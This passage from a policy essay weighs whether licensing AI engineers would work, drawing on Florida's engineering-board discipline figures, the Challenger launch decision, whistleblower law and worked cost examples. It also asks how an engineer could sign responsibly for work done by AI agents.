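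OpenAI plans to centralise and strengthen its incident response process, which suggests that responsibility for dealing with warnings had been too dispersed. OpenAI can fix this without a licensing law. A law would matter most at a company that did not want to fix the problem, although the signer would also need some protection from the employer.

### Signing for work done by AI

Responsible charge depends on one person supervising the work of others. Missouri's 1978 statute required a licensed engineer to direct, continually supervise and check the work of unlicensed employees. Legislators could not have had AI agents in mind, so a court would have to decide whether instructing an agent and reading its results counted as supervision.

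The question becomes more pressing as agents take over more of the work. In an invented example, a company gives its agents research tasks that would each take a person two to four hours, and the agents complete half of them without help. They succeed at 80% of the tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs models for users.

Given these results, a signer should trust the agents more at some stages than at others. An engineer might let an agent monitor a training run, with a person reviewing a sample of its decisions, but would need to check an agent's deployment code much more carefully, because the agents fail at three-quarters of deployment tasks.

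A person would need 200 to 400 hours to do 100 of these tasks. If the engineer gave them to the agents, the agents would complete 50. Checking all 100 results at half an hour each would take 50 hours, and doing the 50 failed tasks by hand would take another 100 to 200 hours, for a total of 150 to 250 hours. Using the agents would still save time, but much less than their speed might suggest.

Engineers might be tempted to skip the checks. Obvious failures, such as a program that will not run, waste only the engineer's time, but the dangerous ones look like successes, and a completion rate does not measure how common they are. As agents improve, their mistakes will become rarer and engineers may look for them less carefully. One engineer could also sign for much more work than Gillum ever did.

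In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), the computer scientist Lauri Lovén argues that AI has undermined the basis of professional credentials. A licence used to certify human judgement, which was scarce. AI can now produce work that looks like competent judgement at almost no cost, so proof that somebody has checked the work has become scarce instead. Lovén writes that licensing systems have "no vocabulary" for what a credential asserts when its holder did not produce the work.

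This opinion article includes no experiment or survey of licensing boards, and it overstates the problem for engineers. An engineer's seal has never meant that the engineer drew the plans. Missouri made Gillum responsible for drawings by people he had never supervised, and the same rule could make an engineer responsible for an agent's work. Lovén is more convincing about competence. A licence shows that someone once passed an examination, not that they can find a mistake in professional-looking work that an AI system produced in minutes.

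Lovén suggests three possible changes. One is to make credential holders strictly liable for any AI-produced work they sign, however careful they were. This would go further than the Hyatt case, where the state had to prove gross negligence. It would encourage caution, but few engineers could pay for the damage a frontier model might cause, and sensible ones might refuse to sign anything.

Lovén's other suggestions are more practical. A regulator could audit and certify the way a team uses AI, including how people check the results. Or it could issue narrower credentials for particular kinds of AI-assisted work, much as pilots need a separate rating for some types of aircraft. Massachusetts's gas regulator similarly wanted signers to know the particular company's pipelines. An AI engineer might be allowed to sign for medical imaging systems, using methods the regulator had examined, but not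 for autonomous agents.

Under any form of licence, the signature should come with a short account of who or what checked the work. For the stroke detector, the final signer might state that she had reviewed the test design herself, that a named doctor had checked 500 of the labels, and that an agent had monitored the training run. She would also have to list anything nobody had checked. A hospital could use that list to decide whether to buy the tool. If the list included something as basic as the test results, she should not sign.

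## Complaints, penalties and loss of the licence

An engineer who signs carelessly for an AI system risks little unless somebody complains and a licensing board acts on the complaint. Florida offers a practical example because its engineering board publishes its procedure, yearly results and a list of unfinished cases.

### How Florida handles a complaint

Anyone can complain about a Florida engineer. Zana Raybon explains in *Disciplinary Actions* that a non-profit company, the Florida Engineers Management Corporation, investigates and prosecutes complaints for the board. She is president of the corporation and executive director of the board. Under state law, the board, not the corporation, decides whether to charge an engineer and what the penalty should be.

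The corporation's staff first check whether a complaint is legally sufficient, meaning it alleges facts that would violate the engineering law. If it is, investigators collect documents and witness statements. Under the Florida Statutes' *Disciplinary proceedings* section, the engineer gets a copy of the complaint and has 20 days to reply in writing. The investigation can continue even if the person who complained changes their mind. Complaints can be anonymous, but Raybon warns that staff may have to close a file if they need more information and have nobody to ask.

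The investigators then report to a probable cause panel of three current or former board members. *The Purpose of Engineering Licensure*, a guide from the Florida Board of Professional Engineers, compares it to a grand jury. The panel meets in private every other month and can close the case, send the engineer a letter of guidance or authorise formal charges. A letter of guidance is a written warning about a fairly minor violation and does not count as discipline.

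An engineer who faces charges can agree to a settlement, ask for an informal hearing before the board, or dispute the facts before an administrative law judge. The judge recommends a decision, but the board makes the final order. Board members who sat on the panel do not take part.

Either side can then ask a court to review the board's final order, so the state's Department of Business and Professional Regulation could challenge a penalty it thought too lenient. The department can also suspend a licence by emergency order before the ordinary process finishes.

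### Three years of penalties

The table uses figures from the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *FEMC Annual Report 2023*, *FEMC Annual Report 2024* and *FEMC Annual Report 2024-25*. Each year runs from July to June.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 208 | 164 | 192 |
| Legally sufficient complaints | 137 | 101 | 96 |
| Formal charges | 105 | 36 | 30 |
| Letters of guidance | 16 | 25 | 21 |
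| Final orders | 85 | 42 | 17 |
| Reprimands | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Probations | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Suspensions | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Voluntary surrenders of a licence | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Revocations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trials before an administrative law judge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the three years the board received 564 complaints and revoked one licence. Many of the complaints did not involve licensed engineers, and some cases take more than a year, so the rows do not all cover the same cases. Even so, revocation is clearly very rare, and final orders usually have much milder results. In 2022–23, for example, the board ordered 77 engineers to take a course on professionalism and ethics.

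The process is also slow. The Florida Engineers Management Corporation is supposed to finish a case or refer it to the board within a year. Its *3rd Quarter Report* shows that 99 cases were more than a year old at the end of March 2026, up from 76 three months earlier. The oldest complaint listed, about mistakes in a sealed report, arrived in December 2020 and was due to reach the probable cause panel in May 2026.

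Like Florida, Texas tends to avoid trials. At its *Regular Quarterly Board Meeting* (2025) in November, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors approved eight disciplinary outcomes, all of them agreed orders, consent orders or informal reprimands. Settlements save time and money, but they rarely produce a reasoned decision about what a competent engineer should have done. An AI profession would need such decisions more than structural engineers do, who can manage without many of them because they have building codes.

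### Why Sharma wants a tribunal as well as the courts

Sharma takes her range of penalties from medical boards. A board can censure someone, fine them, or require training or community service. It can put them on probation and monitor their work, or limit their licence to a particular kind of work. The heaviest penalties are suspension and revocation.

Penalties in the middle of this range may be the most useful for AI. Florida's board sometimes orders project reviews, in which it checks an engineer's later work. Its case list includes reviews after six and eighteen months. An AI board could similarly check the next few evaluations by an engineer who had done one badly.

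Sharma thinks a tribunal could act in many cases where a court could not, because a tribunal needs no plaintiff with a concrete injury. AI often causes harms that are small for each person but large in total, such as slightly biased decisions about thousands of people, and a court may treat each harm as trivial. A colleague could report an engineer to a tribunal for failing to check training data for private information, even if nobody could show that the data had hurt them.

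A tribunal can also judge conduct before it causes an injury, as Missouri's board could have done with the Hyatt Regency engineers. This is an advantage for AI because investigators can check whether somebody ran a required test, even though they often cannot determine why a model produced a particular answer.

A professional commits malpractice when they harm someone by failing to meet the accepted standard of their profession. Malpractice liability lets the injured person sue for compensation.

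NiFhaolain and colleagues call discipline and negligence claims a "twin track". Discipline protects the public from future harm by the same person, while a lawsuit compensates someone the professional has already harmed. If a stroke detector missed a patient's stroke because an engineer had approved it without testing it, the patient could sue and the board could suspend the engineer, without either waiting for the other. The patient would need the lawsuit to get compensation, because the suspension would only stop the engineer from approving another tool.

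Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a reason not to push engineers into bad decisions.

Under the malpractice standard, courts defer to professional custom. Sharma says this protects careful engineers from ill-informed juries, but it could also protect careless ones. If most companies skipped a safety test, an engineer who skipped it could argue that she had followed the custom. A board could avoid this problem by writing a rule that required the test.

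### A complaint about a skipped test

Suppose a company plans to test its stroke detector at three hospitals before releasing it. The third, a small rural hospital, is late sending its scans. The licensed evaluation engineer skips that test but signs a statement that her team has completed all three. A data engineer on the team notices. As far as anyone knows, the tool has not yet harmed a patient.

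The case could fail at the start if the data engineer keeps quiet. Florida protects people who complain in good faith from being sued over the information they provide, but not from being fired by their employer. Complaining anonymously might not hide the engineer's identity if only four people knew about the missing test.

The data engineer would also need evidence. In *Complaints*, its guide for the public, the Texas board asks for copies of drawings, letters and other documents, and warns that it does not have enough staff to investigate complaints based only on suspicion. Her documents would belong to her employer, which might accuse her of taking trade secrets if she gave the board copies.

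Outsiders are less likely to fill this gap than in construction. Most of the Florida board's written complaints come from customers and building department officials, and many of the cases on its list concern documents bearing an engineer's seal, which an outsider could read. A hospital that bought the stroke detector would have no reason to know that a test was missing.

If she did complain, the next stage would depend on what the engineer had signed. A complaint that the engineer had signed a false statement about three completed tests would probably be legally sufficient. If the engineer had signed only that the tool was "adequately tested", the board's staff might close the file, because no rule would define how many hospitals adequate testing must include. A licensing law should therefore require engineers to sign specific statements.

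Investigators would then need the test records. The Texas Administrative Code's *Investigating a Complaint* section lets board staff request documents and inspect sites, and Florida has a statute on subpoenas. But the company would not be the one accused, and it could spend far more on lawyers than a state board. The engineer might also need the records to defend herself, but she would no longer have access to them if she had changed jobs.

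Sharma responds to corporate secrecy by arguing that professions do not treat public safety as a competitive advantage. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge for personal gain, and a law stops the owners of surgical patents from enforcing them against other medical professionals. These are good precedents for sharing safety research, but they do not give an investigator access to a company's files. A legislature would have to make companies keep evaluation records and hand them to the board in confidence. Sharma also proposes that engineers document their decisions, as doctors record consultations, but this would help only if the board could see the documents.

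The engineer might reply that a product manager had told her the third test was finished. If the team was large, the board could spend months working out who had said what. But because she had signed, the board could simply ask whether she had checked first. Disciplining someone would be much harder if the tool had missed strokes in rural patients, because the cause might be wrong labels, a training problem or an old scanner.

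The probable cause panel might then decide that the violation was minor, especially as nobody was hurt, and send a letter of guidance. The engineer would have no disciplinary record.

If the panel did charge her, she could argue at a hearing that the third test was unnecessary because the first two hospitals had treated enough rural patients. Respectable experts might agree, and the board could then lose on competence. The board would have a stronger case that the statement was false, because that does not depend on how many tests were needed.

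Judging by Florida's record, the penalty would most likely be a fine, a required course or probation. None of these would take the stroke detector off the market, because the board licenses only the engineer. She could appeal, though the company might replace the model more than once before a court ruled. The court might overturn the penalty if the board's rule was too vague for her to know what it required.

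The case would be harder still if the evaluation engineer lived abroad, because the board would struggle to get records or witnesses from another country. If the law required a licensed engineer's signature on every medical AI system sold in the United States, the board could at least revoke the engineer's licence. But the engineer might not have a licence if the law covered only work done inside the United States.

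NiFhaolain and colleagues point out that some professional regulators in the European Union must notify their counterparts in other member states when they restrict or ban someone. A similar arrangement for AI would stop a banned engineer from getting a licence in a neighbouring country without the regulator there knowing about the ban, but it would have no effect in a country that did not license AI engineers.

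### Medical boards and under-enforcement

Sharma uses medicine as a model more often than any other profession, and critics have long said its boards are too lenient. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counts serious disciplinary actions by state medical boards, which it defined in its *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2019-2021* as those with a clear impact on a doctor's ability to practise.

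Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* found large differences between states. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?*, Ohio had the highest rate, at 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 licensed doctors, and Indiana had the lowest, at 0.17. The national rate had also fallen, and Public Citizen called many boards "dangerously lax".

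Its argument depends on doctors in one state being about as likely to be incompetent or dishonest as doctors in another. This is probably not exactly true, but it is hard to believe that Ohio's doctors are more than ten times as bad as Indiana's. Indiana was also near the bottom of an earlier ranking reported by The Hospitalist, so its low rate was not limited to one unusual period. Robert Oshel, who co-wrote the rankings, blamed weak enforcement, inadequate budgets and doctors' domination of the boards. The rates do not show which state has the right level of discipline, or whether patients in Ohio are safer.

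Florida's engineering board takes away even fewer licences. Over three years it suspended nine, revoked one and accepted four voluntary surrenders. The Florida Senate has put the number of active licensed engineers in the state at 71,567, which gives a rate of about 0.07 per 1,000 a year. Adding all 14 probations, which Public Citizen might count as serious, raises it to about 0.13, still below the rate for Indiana's medical board. Engineers may do less harm than doctors, partly because building officials check many of their plans. But the figures give little reason to expect an AI board based on the engineering model to be strict.

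Sharma accepts that medical boards enforce their standards too weakly, and she cites descriptions of them as understaffed and poorly funded. Her remedies are more money, open proceedings, lay members with a particular interest in enforcement, and a separate agency to enforce the standards.

More money would help most with delays, but it might be hard to raise if only the people who sign AI systems needed licences. The Texas board collected a little over $6 million in its 2025 financial year from a large number of engineers and surveyors. A board with a few thousand licence holders would collect much less in fees and might face some of the richest companies in the world, so it would need public money.

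Open proceedings would let the public see whether the board was protecting its own members. In Florida, the records of a legally sufficient complaint already become public when the case is dismissed, or ten days after the panel decides whether there is probable cause, unless another law keeps them confidential. Similar openness in AI could make companies even less willing to give up evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the charge, the decision and the reasons, but keep technical details secret where they would help a competitor or an attacker.

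Lay members alone are a weaker remedy. Florida's board had two lay members out of nine in September 2025, and the law requires a current or former lay member on each probable cause panel if one is available. Yet the board's penalties are still mild. A lay member might reasonably insist that a false statement deserves a suspension, but would have to rely on experts to judge whether a test was adequate.

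Sharma suggests that the separate agency be the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. She points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission, not a board of accountants, enforces accounting standards. Using a separate agency is probably her best remedy, because it would take the decision to prosecute away from the engineer's colleagues, and a federal agency could more easily stand up to a large company.

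Such a separation is incomplete in Florida. The Florida Engineers Management Corporation has its own staff and prosecutor, but state law, reproduced in its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), lets the engineering board appoint five of the corporation's seven directors. The board also decides whom to charge. To be fully separate, an AI enforcement agency would need the power to bring charges without the licensing board's permission.

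### Whether revocation would deter anyone

Sharma expects engineers to behave more carefully if they could lose their livelihoods. Whether losing a licence would have that effect depends on how much work the law reserves for licence holders. A doctor who loses her licence cannot treat patients. Under the proposal by NiFhaolain and colleagues, someone who lost the right to work as an AI Architect could no longer sign off systems. They could still go back to programming, possibly on the same team and for a similar salary.

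Sharma's own scheme would reserve much more work for licensed engineers, but it exempts academic research and open-source development. An engineer who lost her licence for releasing a dangerous commercial model could release the next one as open source, or move to a country that did not require a licence. Revocation would be a poor deterrent for an engineer who was happy to do exempt work, but it would still be worthwhile because it would stop her from approving commercial products in the United States.

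Boards must also be willing to pursue people who keep practising without a licence. The Florida board counts work on a revoked licence as unlicensed activity. It generally orders first-time offenders to stop and has usually fined them for a second offence. In one case, a man was accused in March 2021 of using a dead engineer's seal on his own plans. Five years later, the board had ordered him to stop but was still waiting for him to sign a statement that he had.

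Smaller penalties would not deter many AI engineers either. Florida imposed $124,491.75 in fines and costs in 2024–25, an average of about $7,300 per final order. Sharma describes AI pay packages in the high six figures. An engineer who expected a large bonus for releasing a model on time could treat a $7,300 fine as a minor expense.

Florida posts disciplinary cases on the board's website and tells the engineer's employer about the final order. A public finding that an AI engineer had lied about a safety test could hurt her more than a fine if she wanted to work at a hospital or a cautious company. It would have much less effect if her employer had wanted her to skip the test.

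## Whether a licensed engineer can stop a firm's release

The most serious objection to licensing AI engineers is that they do not control what their employers release. An evaluation engineer at the company with the stroke detector might insist on testing it at the third hospital, but executives could have set the testing budget and promised customers a release date long before she saw any results. They can refuse her another month, and if she won't sign, they can ask a colleague to sign, move her to another project or dismiss her. The licensing board could punish her for giving in, but the executives who pressed her would probably not be licensed, so the board could not punish them.

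A licence could even make matters worse. The executives would keep control of the release and most of the profit, and gain a named employee to blame if the tool failed. The public might also believe that the engineer who approved the product was independent, although the engineer's salary depended on approving it.

Mittelstadt accepts much of this objection. He recommends licences for developers of high-risk AI but immediately adds that developers "will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them". Managers press them to cut costs and put the company first, and private companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Employees who put the public first often suffer badly for it. He concludes that AI ethics must cover businesses as well as individuals, because a debate about unethical developers can distract from unethical business models.

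Mittelstadt finds some hope in protests at Google, which decided not to renew a Pentagon contract that had upset its staff. Those employees had influence because many of them objected together, not because they held licences. But he also cites a report that organisers of a Google walkout accused the company of demoting and sidelining them.

### Sharma's hospital comparison

Sharma agrees that companies often tell engineers not to build safer systems, but she thinks a licence would help engineers resist. She told Gosier that members of a licensed profession could dissent from an order "without having to resign".

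She compares the engineer to a doctor. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would force the doctor to commit malpractice. Similarly, if the AI profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not force its engineers to release one. The engineer could point to the rule, and the manager would know that the company could be sued too if they broke it.

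The comparison with doctors is persuasive where the profession has a clear rule, but most pressure at work is less obvious. A hospital that could not double a doctor's patient load might still add two patients a day, and an AI company could shorten a test by a week. The engineer would then have to argue that the shorter test was malpractice, in a field with few agreed standards.

A hospital needs a doctor to treat each patient, so a doctor who refuses withholds something essential. But by the time an AI engineer refuses to sign off on a release, the company already has the finished model on its servers, and someone without a licence could release it unless the law prohibited that.

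Mittelstadt adds that hospitals also face strict rules, which he thinks help stop them from sacrificing patients' health for profit. Doctors may therefore owe some of their independence to these rules. If so, an AI engineer with a similar licence but an unregulated employer would have less power than a doctor.

Sharma's phrase "without having to resign" also leaves out dismissal. A licence does not by itself prevent an employer from firing its holder.

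### The social dilemma

Strümke and colleagues have a better answer to the threat of dismissal, because they explain why an employer might not bother to carry it out. They describe AI development as a social dilemma, where society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but doing so would harm individuals so much that they don't.

Society wants ethical AI, while the company wants to make a profit and survive. The developer wants ethical AI too, but mainly wants to keep her job. If she refuses to build a discriminatory hiring tool, the company replaces her and builds it anyway. Putting an ethicist on the team does not solve the problem, because the ethicist works for the same company and can also be afraid of losing a job.

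A mandatory licence is meant to make an engineer who refuses to go along with a release harder to replace, because any replacement would also need a licence and have to follow the same professional code. Strümke and colleagues think the chance of replacement would then be very small, so the company would have little reason to threaten her.

They extend the argument to companies, which face their own dilemma because a careful company can lose business to a careless one. If no company could find developers willing to do unethical work, none could gain an advantage from it. They therefore think it is best to solve the developer's dilemma first, though they also say legal regulation of companies is necessary.

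An engineer's refusal may not stop a release, because the company needs only one other engineer to sign. If ten licensed engineers could approve the stroke detector, and each had an 80% chance of refusing regardless of what the others did, the chance that all ten would refuse is about 11%. Even if each had a 95% chance of refusing, the company would get a signature about 40% of the time. In practice, a respected colleague's refusal might make the others more cautious, but the company could also start with the engineer it thought most likely to agree.

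### A worked example

The following figures are invented to test the argument. The engineer would lose $300,000 in pay and shares if the company replaced her for refusing to sign. If she signed for an unsafe product, she would have a 2% chance of losing her licence, and with it $2 million in future earnings. Signing would therefore have an expected cost of $40,000.

| Chance that the company replaces her | Chance of losing her licence if she signs | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of signing | Cheaper choice |
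|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | $270,000 | $40,000 | Sign |
| 10% | 2% | $30,000 | $40,000 | Refuse |
| 10% | 1% | $30,000 | $20,000 | Sign |

In the first row, the company can easily replace the engineer, and refusing costs her almost seven times as much as signing. In the second row, a shortage of willing replacements makes refusing cheaper, as Strümke and colleagues hope. In the third row, the board catches half as many offenders, and signing is again cheaper. Even 1% may be too high, given how rarely Florida's engineering board revokes a licence.

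At the 2% level of enforcement, an engineer is better off refusing only if her chance of being replaced is below about 13%. That chance depends on what other engineers do, so her best choice is to do what she expects them to do, and they face the same decision. The same licensing law could therefore produce a profession in which nearly everyone refuses unsafe work or one in which nearly everyone approves it. For refusal to be the better choice even for an engineer certain to be replaced, the board would have to raise the chance of losing a licence above 15%.

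The example leaves out conscience, which leads some people to refuse no matter how much money they would lose. It also leaves out bonuses. A $50,000 bonus for releasing the product on time would raise the cost of refusing in the second row from $30,000 to $80,000, making signing the cheaper choice.

### The Challenger launch

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is a useful test of these arguments because a public inquiry recorded how Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, overruled its engineers. The engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments, letting hot gas escape.

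On 27 January, the evening before the launch, the forecast for launch time was 26°F (-3°C). According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a NASA official, said he was appalled by the recommendation. But Thiokol could in practice have stopped the launch, because Hardy also said he would not fly without its agreement, according to the commission testimony of Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project.

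Thiokol's engineers could not stop the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. When the company's staff left a conference call with NASA to talk privately the night before, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, continued to argue against launching. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision, and another of them, Joseph Kilminster, signed the fax that recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

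McDonald's role most closely resembles a licensed engineer's refusal. He was at the launch site in Florida, and KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) says he refused to sign the form approving the launch. His supervisor signed instead, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2021). But NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, told the commission that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign and that Kilminster signed all such documents. On either account, the launch went ahead despite McDonald's opposition because someone else at the company could sign.

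In the worked example's terms, the chance of replacement was close to 100%, and replacement took a few hours at most. A personal licence would have changed this only if the law had allowed no one but a licensed engineer responsible for the joints to sign. The pressure would then probably have fallen on Lund, who ran the engineering department. He had presented the recommendation to wait but changed his mind that night.

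Fear of losing a licence might have made Lund keep opposing the launch. But the evidence was less clear before the launch than it seems now. Soot had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger. A licensing board might have found Lund's judgement reasonable, especially if the shuttle had returned safely.

Lund's explanation suggests a better rule. Engineers normally had to prove that the boosters were ready to fly, but he said that NASA's challenge had left them trying to prove that the boosters would fail, which they could not do. If Lund had needed to sign a statement that tests had shown the joint to be safe at the forecast temperature, doubt would have been a reason to wait. An AI engineer should have to confirm that a model has passed specified tests. Otherwise, a manager could demand that the engineer prove the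 model will cause harm.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the most determined opponents of the Challenger launch, did not think he should have had a veto. He told the Rogers Commission that managers had a right to listen to an engineer and then decide. A licensing law that required an engineer's agreement to a release would take away managers' power to overrule the engineer, as well as changing the penalties for bad work.

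*Challenger* is one case, and such cases are a biased sample because when a company listens to an engineer and delays a launch, there is usually no disaster to investigate. We therefore cannot estimate from Thiokol's history how often engineers, with or without a licence, succeed in stopping unsafe work.

### Requiring the signature

The simplest way to give the engineer more power is to make it illegal to release certain AI systems without her signature. Massachusetts did something similar for risky gas work after the Merrimack Valley explosions. Somebody outside the company would still have to check for the signature, because AI has no equivalent of a building official who checks a model before release. Hospitals could refuse to buy medical AI tools without one. For a chatbot that the company runs itself, a regulator would probably have to check.

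The law would also have to stop the company from asking one engineer after another until somebody agreed. It could require any engineer who refuses to sign to send her written reasons to the licensing board, and any later signer to read those reasons and answer them in writing. A second engineer could still sign, but a careless signature would be much easier to punish. In the worked example, this rule would lower the chance of replacement and raise the chance that someone who signed badly would lose a licence.

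A complete veto would also have dangers. The first engineer might be wrong, and if the stroke detector worked well, patients could suffer while the company waited. She might also use her signature as leverage in an argument about pay. A quick review by an outside engineer, chosen by the licensing board rather than the company, would be a sensible way to settle disputes. Such a review could be difficult for a frontier model, since few outsiders would know enough about it and many of them would work for competitors.

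### Protection from retaliation

McDonald's career survived with help from Congress, which most engineers who lose their jobs cannot expect. After he told the commission that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch, the company demoted him. Edward Markey, a member of Congress, then introduced a resolution threatening to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. According to KPBS, the company relented, made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints.

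American AI workers have limited whistleblower protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report violations of the law. But many of the risks that worry AI employees are not illegal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter about this gap and about confidentiality agreements that stopped them from speaking.

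One of the 13, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His dispute was about speaking after he left, not approving a product, but it suggests that the $300,000 in the worked example may be too low. If refusing put $2 million at risk, even a 10% chance of replacement would have an expected cost of $200,000, five times the cost of signing.

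Federal protection designed for AI workers was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. The next month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders about AI safety. They said whistleblower protection deserved Congress's attention but left it out of their minimum demands. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled that month, when Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two safety bills.

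California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, includes whistleblower protections, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. The law protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who signed a frontier model's safety evaluation would probably qualify, but a colleague who prepared its data might not. The protection for people who warn of public danger also applies only to catastrophic risks, so it would not normally cover a warning about a faulty stroke detector.

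A licensing law could fill part of this gap without mentioning whistleblowers. If the law made it illegal to release medical AI without completing certain tests, an engineer who reported a missing test would be reporting a violation, which ordinary whistleblower laws are meant to cover. But refusing to sign is different from reporting to the authorities, so legislators should explicitly protect both. The ban on dismissal that NiFhaolain and colleagues propose for AI Architects could cover a refusal to sign.

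Engineers would still have trouble proving why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell who is right. A law could help by presuming that a dismissal soon after a refusal was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise.

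Even good legal protection might not change the engineer's decision in the first row of the worked example. If she had a 50% chance of recovering the full $300,000 in court, the expected cost of refusing would fall from $270,000 to $135,000, still far more than the $40,000 cost of signing. She would need about an 85% chance of recovering the money for the two costs to be equal. Compensation would also come long after the release.

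### Insurance and a portable licence

Sharma's proposal that employers pay for malpractice insurance would make some unsafe orders more expensive for the company. She points out that hospitals have set up boards to review patients' deaths, partly to reassure themselves that malpractice was not the cause. An AI company might similarly investigate failures more carefully if those failures could raise its premiums.

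The effect of insurance on the engineer is less certain. It would reduce her fear of being sued, and if her employer chose and paid for the policy, the insurer would have a reason to keep the employer happy. Insurance would better support an engineer's refusal if the insurer could see written refusals and charge more, or withdraw cover, when the company ignored them. The policy should also continue to cover her earlier work after she leaves, so that her employer cannot use the threat of losing cover to keep her quiet.

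Sharma also argues that an engineer could take her licence to another company or use it to reassure investors in her own. If finding a new job quickly cut the cost of dismissal from $300,000 to $40,000, refusing to sign would cost her less than signing, even with a 90% chance of replacement. A quick move is plausible for someone who builds medical software, because many companies do similar work. It is less plausible for someone who evaluates frontier models, because few companies build them and they might all know of her reputation for refusing to sign.

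### Duties on the company

All these measures try to help an employee resist her employer, but a legislature could instead give the employer a reason to listen to her. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so its final wording could affect California's protections.

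A duty of care would make an engineer's refusal more valuable even if the company found someone else to sign. If the product later hurt people, her written reasons would be evidence that the company had known about the danger. Suppose that releasing a product a month early is worth $5 million to a company. If there is a 1% chance of having to pay $200 million for an accident, the expected cost is $2 million, and releasing early makes financial sense. If ignoring a written warning raises that chance to 5%, the expected cost rises to $10 million, and the company would do better to wait. The warning could therefore give executives a reason of their own to delay, which a threat to the engineer's licence cannot do.

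The law could also require a company that overruled its engineer to send her objection to the regulator and, for a product such as the stroke detector, to the hospitals buying it. It could require a named executive to sign the decision to overrule her. The company would still have the final say, but it could no longer present a disputed decision as unanimous. The Challenger commission found that the senior NASA officials responsible for the launch had not known that Thiokol's engineers opposed it. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that NASA would not have launched if his team had known about the 53°F recommendation. He had an obvious reason to say so after seven deaths, but it is reasonable to think that some officials would have hesitated.

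ARI and its allies asked for mandatory government standards and for independent audits of advanced models before companies use them internally or release them. An auditor does not depend on the company's managers for promotion, though the company may still pay for the audit, but an employee usually knows more about what went wrong during development. The two would work best together, with the auditor free to question the licensed engineer in private.

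If a company already has strong duties, a licensed engineer can make them more effective by telling regulators what its managers would prefer to hide. If the company has none, the objection that the engineer lacks control is largely right, and the licence mainly identifies someone to punish. A legislature that wants personal licences should therefore impose duties on companies at the same time.

### Deciding what to build

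An engineer with a secure job, whose signature was required for any release, would still control only part of what her company does. She could block the stroke detector until it passed its tests, and managers who knew this might plan better tests from the start. But she could not make them pay for a safer design or for work on a different disease.

Sharma hopes that a profession could influence a firm's larger decisions by refusing whole categories of work. The American Medical Association prohibits doctors from assisting in torture, and she thinks AI engineers might refuse to build facial recognition for the police until officers were better trained. A shared rule would be much stronger than one engineer's refusal, because the company could not turn to another member of the profession to do the work.

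It would also give engineers great influence over public policy. Voters might want the police to have facial recognition even if most engineers did not. Strümke and colleagues say that society should decide what is ethical with everyone affected, and that developers should not be at the centre of those decisions. That is a good reason to limit the profession's bans to practices that are widely condemned or technically unsound, such as selling a hiring test that does not work.

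Executives currently make most of the important choices about which AI to build. Google developed facial recognition that could identify strangers but decided it was too dangerous to release, according to Sharma, and Clearview AI later sold a similar product. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly with a warning about existential risk. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, as Lau and colleagues report. The warning may have had some influence, but only the companies' leaders could order a pause.

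Competition limits those leaders too. Sharma supports slowing down, but she told Gosier she did not expect the United States to do so unless competing countries agreed to do the same, since China was producing models of comparable power.

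## Costs, competition and legal limits

Licensing would change competition within countries as well as between them, because it limits who can do the work. Employers may have to pay licensed engineers more, and those engineers usually help decide how many others can get a licence.

### Wages, jobs and quality

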